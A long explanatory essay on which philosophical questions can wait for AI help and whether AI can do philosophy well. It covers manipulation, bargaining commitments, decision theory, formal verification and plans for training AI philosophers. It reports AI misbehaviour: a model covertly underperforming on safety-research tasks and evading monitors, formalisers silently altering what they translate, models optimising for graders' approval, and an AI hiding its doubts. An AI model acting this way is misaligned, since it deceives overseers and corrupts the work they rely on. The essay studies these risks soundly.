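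- The opportunity may close. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many drones countries build later.
- Some preparation takes years, however clever the AI. Treaties need negotiation, and the people who will make the decisions need time to learn.

They add that early work can make AI help available sooner. For instance, people can collect good training data or state a question clearly enough for an AI to work on it.

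A question's urgency also depends on how complete an answer people need. A full answer would be a theory that settles new cases correctly. A good-enough rule handles the cases likely to come up and makes only tolerable mistakes. People can also keep their options open by preventing anyone from acting irreversibly on a wrong answer. The table applies this distinction to five questions.

| Question | When it falls due | What people need by then |
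|---|---|---|
| What counts as manipulation? | Before very capable AIs advise people, including safety researchers | A good-enough rule, and people who can tell when it fails |
| How should AIs bargain? | Before AIs can make binding commitments | Rules against hasty commitments |
| Do AI systems matter morally? | As soon as one of them does, which people might not notice | Cheap precautions that people can revise |
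| Who should get the resources of space? | Before anyone can settle other star systems, and earlier for treaties | An agreement to hold off |
| Is a larger population better? | Before anyone makes a permanent choice that depends on it | Nothing yet, if nobody makes such a choice |

### Manipulation

Carlsmith argues that AIs must apply the concept of manipulation before anyone can safely use them to clarify it. He expects a superintelligence to know very well how people would classify a new case, but he is more worried about whether it will act on their concept or a slightly different one. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which mostly coincides with honesty. The difference might never show in everyday conversation, but very capable AIs will constantly face unfamiliar cases. One might have to decide whether an interaction involving a million bots and some highly complex data structure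 is manipulative, and it might be unable to explain the situation to a human.

Even when a person could understand the case, asking them may not help. Suppose the company's AI adviser is checking whether it may remind a customer of past regrets to stop them from cancelling a savings plan. It predicts that the customer would say yes to "May I help you stick to your plans?" and no to "May I use your regrets to change your mind?" Both questions describe the same behaviour, so the adviser can choose the answer by choosing the wording. It could show the customer both versions, but it would still have to choose their order and explain why it was asking, and it may be able to predict the effects of those choices too.

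People can avoid some of this by deciding on rules in advance, when no AI is choosing the words. For example, the company might require its adviser to be willing to tell customers what effect it expects each message to have on them. This rule would sometimes forbid the doctor's gently worded diagnosis, but the company could accept that. The rule might also miss the gradual dependence that comes from thousands of individually harmless messages, so the company should also track whether its customers change over time in ways that similar people who don't use the adviser do not.

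Carlsmith recommends training AIs on examples of people extending a concept to real cases, more than on the broad theoretical arguments in academic papers. He also thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend our concepts, and that people might extend them differently even after careful reflection. If so, nobody will find a single full answer to what counts as manipulation, and a modest rule that many people can accept becomes more attractive.

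One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that a world where AIs face such dilemmas is already "absurdly dangerous", and asks whether he would prefer a pause if one were possible. A pause would give people more time to answer the philosophical question, because it needs an answer only when AIs become this capable.

### Bargaining and commitments

AIs that negotiate with each other may be able to bind themselves in ways people can't, for instance by changing their own code. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains why this could be dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash. AIs that care only about the consequences of their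 actions could likewise have a reason to commit before thinking carefully.

Good intentions may not be enough to prevent this. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree about which demands are fair. A simple example shows how far apart two reasonable standards of fairness can be. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of something and get nothing if they don't agree. A can use all 100 units, but B can use at most 50. Let b be the number of units B gets.

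- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, (100 − b) × b. This is largest when b = 50, so each gets 50.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have used. So (100 − b)/100 = b/50, which means that B gets 33⅓ and A gets 66⅔.

If A insists on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B on its Nash share, together they demand 116⅔ units. Both standards are exact, and economists have proved which assumptions lead to each. Fair division is already a technical question in that sense, but A and B could still go to war over it.

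Kokotajlo argues that even clever AIs that foresee a commitment race could fall into it, because each gains by committing earlier, when it knows less, although all would do better by learning more first. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a way out for artificial superintelligence. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more thought.

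The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AIs, is looking for methods that don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. One is to give an AI a surrogate goal. In the version that *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes, the AI cares as much about preventing some substitute harm as about preventing the real one. For example, an AI that protects a factory might care just as much about a worthless file. Someone who would have threatened the factory can then threaten the file and expect the same concessions, but if negotiations fail, only the file is lost. This works only if the other side believes the AI cares about the file.

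People could lose this option by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, though the developers could easily have written in an exception. The group wants to find out soon which early decisions would rule such methods out. It plans to leave some other questions to AI research assistants, including how an AI's views on decision theory affect its willingness to use these methods.

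Decision theory is hard to postpone, because any AI that makes decisions already has some way of making them. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found in early 2026 that seven leading models all gave the same answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle philosophers use to test theories of rational choice. Developers may also change a model's views on decision theory without meaning to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1.

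The researchers sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If half the attempts cooperate, the averages are:

- Cooperating: (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15 ≈ −0.07
- Defecting: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 ≈ 1.07

Training therefore favours defection, even though 16 cooperators would get 1 point each and 16 defectors would get nothing.

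After this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. Under that theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes and ignores what the choice reveals about its copies. On a benchmark of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from the rival theory, evidential decision theory, to causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. The researchers designed the experiment so that they could observe the effect with few resources. They expect that the pressure may be much weaker in ordinary training and that developers might easily override it. But developers don't need to know which theory is right to check whether their training pushes a model towards one of them.

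### The moral status of AI systems

An AI system has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse include digital minds among the problems for which some opportunities may close before superintelligence can help.

If an AI system can suffer, it may do so before people find the right theory of consciousness, and finding it later won't undo the harm. The harm could be very large, since companies can run many copies of one system. Giving votes or property to systems that feel nothing would also be a serious mistake, and it might be very hard to reverse.

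The commenter who wants scientific answers to these questions expects neuroscience and the experience of building minds to settle much of the debate about consciousness, but that could take a long time. Meanwhile, people can take easy precautions, such as keeping copies of retired systems, and avoid giving AIs powers that nobody can withdraw. Leike's suggestion that the question of moral status can wait a while is easier to accept if people take these steps.

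### Space and the long reflection

Governments may agree on some of the rules for settling other star systems long before anyone can do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They suggest an agreement to send no settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, or none without widespread approval. Diplomats wouldn't have to decide on a just division of the galaxy first, because people could work out how to govern space later, with the help of superintelligence.

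Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will have power. The United States and China, for example, might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. On average, both options give a country the same amount. But if the value of resources grows with the square root of a country's share, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and the gamble is worth only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Both countries would gain by promising in advance that the winner will share, but once one has won, the winner no longer has that reason to agree.

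In the long reflection, people would postpone settling space for far longer while they worked on philosophy. Dai recalls getting the idea from an interview with MacAskill but isn't sure who first suggested it. Dai considers it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years. A long reflection would delay most of the other deadlines, but before it began people would have to decide who takes part, what counts as breaking the agreement and who enforces it, and these are partly philosophical questions. They would also have to avoid manipulating one another throughout.

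People could instead divide the resources at once and let everyone decide how to use their share. But a commenter on Dai's essay points out that everyone might then be horrified by what somebody else does.

### Population ethics

Population ethics is about how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose one future contains 10 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, and another contains 100 billion people with a welfare of 2 each. The larger population has twice the total welfare but only a fifth of the average, and philosophers have serious objections to judging outcomes by either measure. The question would matter greatly to someone deciding how to populate a galaxy, but a company can build a safe AI adviser without answering it. The same is probably true of infinite ethics, which is about how to compare outcomes in a universe with infinitely many people.

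These questions can wait as long as nobody acts on an answer in a way that can't be undone. Another commenter on Dai's essay suggests that people should never implement a philosophical answer irreversibly, and that different groups could try different answers in different places. The commenter admits this could mean giving up an astronomical amount of value. If total welfare is what matters, for example, every year without new settlements is a loss. But if the resources last a billion years, a century's delay uses up roughly one ten-millionth of that time, while a wrong permanent choice could lose nearly all the value.

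### When people can afford to be wrong

Carlsmith replies that life goes on after philosophical mistakes, whether they are about if an everyday remark was dishonest or if a fetus is a person. He expects AIs to make such mistakes too, and sometimes to cause people to make them.

This is a good reply when people can notice the mistake and still correct it. If a company starts with a poor definition of honesty, customers complain and the company writes a better one. It also helps that people make different mistakes, because those who disagree can point out what the others have missed.

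History supports the reply less than it seems to. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and life did not simply go on for the enslaved. Shah thought philosophical progress in recent centuries had improved the world faster than new technology had led people's values astray. But he admitted this was not a very good argument, because if our ancestors' values had become corrupted, we would not see it as corruption.

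The reply is weakest for binding commitments and manipulation. People or AIs make binding commitments so that they can't change their minds later. If the company's adviser has a mistaken idea of manipulation, every copy will make the same mistake with every customer. Normally the company would learn about the mistake from complaints, but the adviser can also influence whether customers complain.

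## Whether AI systems can do the philosophical work left to them

Anyone who leaves a foundational question to AI needs a system that can resolve it. In 2026, AI systems became extremely good at answering mathematical questions that people had already stated precisely. There is much less evidence that they can handle questions nobody has stated precisely, and that evidence is harder to interpret.

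### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer djbinder, ranks the open problems of mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

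djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This suggests that AI is not mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a machine can search through many candidates.

Each result also took only about three hours of ordinary computing. In early October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the day of the release as perhaps the biggest in the history of mathematics. The papers solve 63% of these problems completely and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven.

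The case for waiting rests partly on the premise that later AI systems will be better than we are at technical questions, which is now hard to doubt. An agent foundations researcher who has an exact conjecture but no proof has good reason to try an AI system first.

### What a proof guarantees

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems, but nobody has to read them to know that the proof is correct. A reader only has to check the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, to make sure the theorem is about positive whole numbers and powers greater than 2.

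Deciding what to prove takes more thought with software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern 239 "fuzz tests", small programs that feed a library varied data to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that these programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee covers specified inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

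Ordinary testing could not establish that the library never crashes, because testers can try only some of the inputs. But the same property could be proved of a library that turned every photograph into a black square instead of decoding it. To rule that out, somebody would have to state exactly what a correctly decoded photograph is and then prove that the library produces one. Anthropic and Theorem had a convenient property to start from, because other people had already written the fuzz tests and hardly anyone wants a program to crash.

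Often there is no obvious choice of what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) uses the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. One could prove that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can hold up all the others. These are different theorems, and each depends on further assumptions, such as whether the computer can run out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard the choice is, but the example supports their point.

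### Whether machines can choose the statement

If AI could choose the right statement and also prove it, people could hand over much more of the work. Autoformalisation, in which a system translates a claim from ordinary mathematical language into a formal one, is an easier task to start with, because somebody has already decided what to say and the system only has to preserve the meaning.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with a theorem that students learn in their first or second year: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a compact set, so a continuous curve drawn over them has a highest point. Here are three translations, put back into words:

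- If a compact set is not empty, it contains a point x where the function is at least as high as it is at every point y in the set.
- The same, but without "if it is not empty".
- If a compact set is not empty, then for every point y in it there is some point x where the function is at least as high as it is at y.

The first is faithful to the theorem. The second is false because an empty set has no highest point. The third is trivially true because we can always choose x to be y. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, so an AI that proved the third would seem to have proved the theorem, even though it had proved almost nothing.

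*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measures such failures by taking correct steps from worked solutions and altering them to make them wrong. A faithful translation of a false step should also be false. One original step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. *FaithformBench* changed 45 to 51. When a specialised translation system called Kimina translated the altered step, it added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in standard logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

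All four specialised systems that Cornish and colleagues tested often corrected errors silently in this way. The systems that were best at translating correct steps also did this most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it significantly less.

A similar problem affects *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had misrepresented about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) but about 19% of incorrect ones (22 of 117). In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, which left two matrices that could not be multiplied. The Lean version wouldn't compile with the mistake in it, so the system kept revising it until the mistake was gone, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

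This is a problem for using AI to catch errors in reasoning, because the translation is least reliable when the reasoning contains an error. But people write bad formal statements too, and AI can help to find them. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified programming and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) reports that agents can produce good specifications after several rounds of criticism and revision, though it describes matching a specification to what people intended as perhaps the most important open problem.

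People therefore still do a good deal of this work. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of versions. Someone may have to read a thousand lines of Lean for a whole cryptographic protocol, but the reviewers found this significantly easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

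So machines are taking over part of the work of choosing the formal statement, and they will probably take over more. In all these cases, though, somebody could compare the formal version with what they meant. The programmers of a photograph decoder, for example, can look at the pictures. The company with the AI adviser has no such standard, because it wants a definition of manipulation to help it work out what it means. It can ask an AI for fifty exact definitions and for proofs about each of them. But to choose between them, it will have to do philosophy by considering cases, deciding which intuitions to keep and asking what the definition is for.

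### Whether philosophy is different in kind

Wei Dai expects AI to be worse at this part because nobody has an explicit account of good philosophical reasoning. Mathematics and science have at least rough accounts. The axioms of set theory and the rules of logic specify what counts as a proof, and Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for learning from observations. Dai admits that both are far from complete, but challenges anyone who considers philosophy a science to produce something like Solomonoff induction for philosophy.

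Timothy Williamson considers philosophy one science among others, and thinks theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. He argues for this mostly by attacking proposed differences between philosophy and other sciences one at a time. If someone claims that philosophers, unlike scientists, study words or concepts, he replies either that the difference is insubstantial or that the claim misdescribes philosophy, science or both. He does not seem to have discussed Dai's proposed difference.

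In an online discussion of the two views in 2026, one critic took a list of Williamson's claims and replaced "philosophy" with "religion". Most of the claims sounded about as plausible as before. This is a little unfair to Williamson, since the list left out his arguments. The critic's more important point was that an AI that concludes that quantum mechanics is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5, will soon fail at something, but an AI that reaches a terrible conclusion about ethics may suffer no failure unless people are still able to object.

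This question seems more useful than whether philosophy counts as a science. Mathematicians do no experiments either, yet AI learned mathematics very quickly. It didn't need a theory of how mathematicians think of proofs, because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. So Dai's observation that people lack an explicit theory of philosophical reasoning doesn't by itself show that AI can't learn it. The greater obstacle is that there is no automatic way to check philosophical answers, which Williamson could accept without giving up his view.

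Even a modest disadvantage for philosophy could matter if progress is fast. Suppose AI makes science a hundred times faster and philosophy fifty times faster. After two years, people would have 200 years' worth of new technology and 100 years' worth of new philosophy to help them decide what to do with it.

Dai has also explained why training AI to imitate philosophers may not be enough. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to a kind of computer, described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can revise its answers. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is right, but it gives no signal when it has stopped, so an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final. If the computer also has internal states that we can't see, a copy trained on everything it has printed so far might agree with it up to now but eventually settle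 on a different answer.

The essay divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and learning from them in ways that change how one does both in future. For example, someone who has absorbed Gettier's counterexamples will read every later definition of knowledge with luck in mind. It may not be too hard to train an AI to evaluate arguments as people now do. If people then searched for the arguments that the AI rates most highly, its ratings would reflect how people judged arguments before any further learning. Dai doesn't see how anyone can be confident that such a search won't end in disaster.

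A commenter suggested building various models of philosophical reasoning, improving them, and acting only on conclusions that most of them accept. Dai thought all the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would test for, because nobody knew they existed. This is a fair objection to relying on agreement alone, though human philosophers could have such blind spots too.

### Checking an answer and finding one

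If we could easily check philosophical answers, it would matter less how an AI arrived at them. One participant in the 2026 discussion thought that in any field it should be far easier to verify a correct answer than to find it. This is true of formal proofs. If a proof is 1,000 symbols long and there are 50 symbols to choose from, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings to search, but a computer can check any one of them almost instantly.

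Checking an answer isn't always much easier than finding one, however. Another participant compared two questions about chess, "What is the best move?" and "Is this move the best?" Suppose White has 30 legal moves. Anyone with a quick way of answering the second question could answer the first by using it at most 30 times, so checking can't be much easier than finding. For chess generalised to boards of any size, both tasks take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

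Judging a philosophical argument may be similar. To know that an argument succeeds, we would need to know that every objection has a good reply, that every objection to that reply also has a good reply, and so on. A judge would have to explore the same tree of possible debates as the person who came up with the argument.

The first participant was not convinced, and argued that if the only reason to think a move is best is that someone has tried all the others, nobody has learned anything that applies to another position. If philosophers have nothing better than endless arguments and counterarguments, neither people nor machines should base decisions on the result. The participant asked for an example of useful knowledge that isn't far easier to verify now than it was to acquire.

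It is hard to think of many examples of knowledge that can't be checked, but this may be because people count something as knowledge only once they can check it. It doesn't follow that every question we need to answer has a checkable answer, and a company that must decide this year what its AI adviser is allowed to say can't wait for one.

We should expect AI to become useful for refuting philosophical proposals before people can rely on it to establish them, because counterexamples are often easy to check. It might take an AI a long search to come up with the doctor who words a diagnosis gently, but a reader can see within a minute that the case is a problem for the proposed definition of manipulation. A general definition is harder to check because it has to survive objections that nobody has raised yet. Most of the results that philosophers already agree on are also refutations.

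Proofs in ethics fall somewhere in between. In 2000, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that a set of attractive principles for comparing populations can't all be true. Anyone can check such a proof, but it doesn't determine which principle to give up. Michael Dickens asked Claude for three new results of this kind. One seemed somewhat interesting but fairly obvious, another followed from a single definition, and the third was a special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. A reader who had used language models for formal philosophy also found them surprisingly bad at it, even at the mathematical parts. Three attempts with one model can't show much about the systems of late 2026, which are far better at mathematics. But the main problem was that the results weren't worth proving, which a proof checker can't detect.

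Philosophy also differs from chess in having no agreed way to tell who has succeeded. A beginner can't tell whether a grandmaster's chess move was the best one, but can easily tell who won the game. This is why people trust chess programs, although nobody can follow all of their calculations.

### What the existing tests measure

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI reasons about philosophical subjects, and much of the work concerns decision theory. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

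An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence of what the predictor did:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 on average.

A causal decision theorist objects that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. Either way, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

The largest collection of such questions is DTBench, from Redwood Research. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. There are objectively correct answers to 407 of the 537, and the other 130 probe a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

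This division limits what a score can show. A question with a correct answer might ask what causal decision theory recommends in an unfamiliar case. Answering it takes careful reasoning, and a model that gets such questions wrong is unlikely to do good work on decision theory. But a model could get all 407 questions right and still have no good way of deciding which theory to follow. No one, including Oesterheld and his colleagues, has a marking scheme for that decision.

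*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that, in a December 2024 paper, models that scored higher on questions that have a correct answer were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. So were models with more general ability, as measured by a broad knowledge test and by users' preferences between chatbots.

The more capable models may favour one-boxing because they reason better and see that it is right, or because they have something else in common, such as training on similar text. A correlation can't separate these explanations. Human experts are more divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 39% of the philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one.

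The early 2026 models also gave a surprising combination of answers. In a second puzzle, a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking, but the simplest version of evidential decision theory recommends against it, because smoking is a sign of having the gene. The models took one box and chose to smoke, so their answers fit neither theory in its simplest form. Some more elaborate theories recommend both choices. But the models could also be repeating whichever answer is more popular in each case, and we can't tell which explanation is right from multiple-choice answers alone.

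A model's attitudes can also shift for reasons unrelated to argument, as they did after the training in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*. If developers later ask such a model which decision theory is true, its answer will partly reflect the scoring used in its training.

Outside decision theory, the evidence is mostly people's impressions. Bentham's Bulldog places current models somewhere below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. That may well be right, but it is an expert's impression of how good the arguments look, and an AI could learn to make arguments that look better without getting closer to the truth.

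### Plans for training AI philosophers

The same essay, written for the research organisation Forethought, contains some of the most specific proposals for getting around the lack of a check. It puts the chance that AIs could in principle find the right moral answers at 60%, with no date attached. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that even if AIs fall short of the right answers, they will probably come closer than humans do.

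The main reason for optimism is an analogy with humans. Evolution made our ancestors clever for reasons unrelated to philosophy, and some philosophical ability came with the cleverness. Superintelligent AI might acquire such ability in the same way, and developers, unlike evolution, can aim for it directly. One worry is that reasoning may only make beliefs consistent, so a thinker who starts with the wrong intuitions could reason perfectly and still end up wrong. Another is that a system that has never felt pain may be unable to see why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models pick up human judgements from human writing, and that people could build conscious AIs if consciousness turned out to be necessary. The second remedy would require knowing which systems are conscious, which is another unsolved philosophical question.

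One of the plans is a ladder of graders. It relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce:

1. Human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions.
2. Developers train AIs to do well on these grades, until the AIs are somewhat better than the graders.
3. These AIs grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

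Developers could run several ladders with different models and trust the conclusions on which they converge.

Even by the essay's own account, the ability to recognise better work may run out at some level, and skill may not lead to agreement, since an ideal Kantian might reason exactly as well as an ideal utilitarian. Errors may also accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of grading the next by a sound standard, independently of the others. The chance that all the grading is sound is then about 60% after ten generations (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% after twenty. A later generation might notice an earlier mistake, but it will have learned its standards from graders who made that mistake.

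Agreement among AI models is useful evidence only if they reached their answers fairly independently. If seven people report the same news from the same newspaper, we have one source. The leading models have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement about Newcomb's problem is weaker evidence than agreement among seven philosophers who worked separately.

The other plan comes from Carl Shulman, a longtime writer on advanced AI, and Bentham's Bulldog considers it arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to follow different rules of reasoning. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, others to simple general principles. The systems would then compete on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would put the philosophical questions to the winners, or to a mixture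 of them so that the answers don't depend on one system's quirks.

This gives philosophy something like the chess player's record of wins, but the record comes from other fields, and methods that work there may not work in ethics. The contest also can select only for differences that affect the score. Two systems could be equally good at forecasting wars and harvests even if one of them thinks suffering matters less when it happens far away. Both can predict how many people a famine will kill, so no forecasting contest will distinguish them. If right answers in ethics depend on having the right starting intuitions, as the essay concedes they may, Shulman's plan could leave the most important differences in place.

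The plan should still eliminate some bad reasoners. A system that is overconfident, ignores evidence or can't follow a long argument will probably do badly at both forecasting and philosophy. The plan therefore seems better for ruling out systems than for choosing the one whose answers people should act on.

### Ability and willingness

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's capability to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do it when it matters, and says an AI needs both. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability by default, since a system that is better than humans at everything is better at this too. He therefore worries more about disposition, though he notes that people may need the capability earlier than it would arrive by default.

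He compares ethics with research arguing that a new technology is safe, which is also hard to check. Different species of intelligent aliens would probably arrive at similar ways of doing safety research, because some ways of reasoning predict accidents better than others. It is less clear that they would agree about whether to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral ideas to such a case, but we may still care a great deal that an AI extends them in our way. Teaching it to do so might be more like bringing up a child in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

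Feedback is also scarcer in ethics than in forecasting. People can practise on short forecasts and grade those, even though they can't check a prediction about the next decade in advance. The history of moral opinion shows how it has changed, but not whether it changed for the better.

Carlsmith thinks developers can try many approaches. They can collect examples of people reasoning about real cases, have the best human philosophers evaluate AI reasoning, and use AI to help with evaluations that are too hard for people alone. They can also let models reflect on their own principles in a contained environment to see what views they reach, and examine the models' reasoning as well as their conclusions.

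In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai doubts that these tools are good enough:

- Feedback from human philosophers is slow and expensive, and nobody has a trustworthy standard to check it against.
- Human judgement may not hold up when a superhuman system is optimising for approval.
- Methods for using AI to help supervise AI have been disappointing so far, and philosophy poses special difficulties for them.
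- An AI may seem philosophically competent without having learned every important part of how humans do philosophy.
- People disagree so much about philosophy that much of it must be wrong, including many of the methods.

The worry about human judgement applies directly to the AI adviser. Suppose the company trains a model to write arguments about what counts as manipulation and rewards the ones that expert graders find convincing. The model will learn what convinces these graders. Some of that will be good reasoning, but some may be flattering phrasing or a clever choice of examples. In that case, the company would be relying on manipulative arguments to decide what counts as manipulation, and the graders would have trouble noticing.

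Dai's last point is about whose philosophy an AI should learn. Some families would see an elder's steady pressure on a grandchild to marry as ordinary guidance, while others would call it manipulation. A developer can train the AI in one tradition and impose that tradition on everybody else, or try to reproduce the whole range of traditions, including their mistakes. Dai finds neither option attractive. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem and compares it with the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to, but doesn't try to settle it.

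Some evidence suggests that models don't always use the abilities they have. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was underperforming, and the company's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

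This would be even harder to detect in philosophy than in code, where people can run a program and count what works. A weak argument about consciousness might come from a model that can't do better, one that isn't trying, or one that prefers people to believe the conclusion.

Training might also make an AI worse at philosophy. Dai points out that nobody has settled what values are, so a competent philosopher should be uncertain about them. An AI with this uncertainty can't be sure it ought to serve humans, because some theories of value imply that it ought to do something else. Training it to obey more reliably may therefore teach it to avoid such doubts or keep them to itself. One reader suggested having one system study philosophy without acting on its conclusions while others follow instructions. Dai's problem might be milder for the system studying philosophy, since developers would have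 less reason to train doubts out of it, but people would still have to decide when to believe its conclusions.

Dai later noticed that AIs that are bad at philosophy might still help in one narrow way, by realising that they are bad at it, understanding how dangerous that is, and advising people to pause. Dai expects AIs to lack this strategic understanding by default too, but thinks developers may find it somewhat easier to teach than philosophy.
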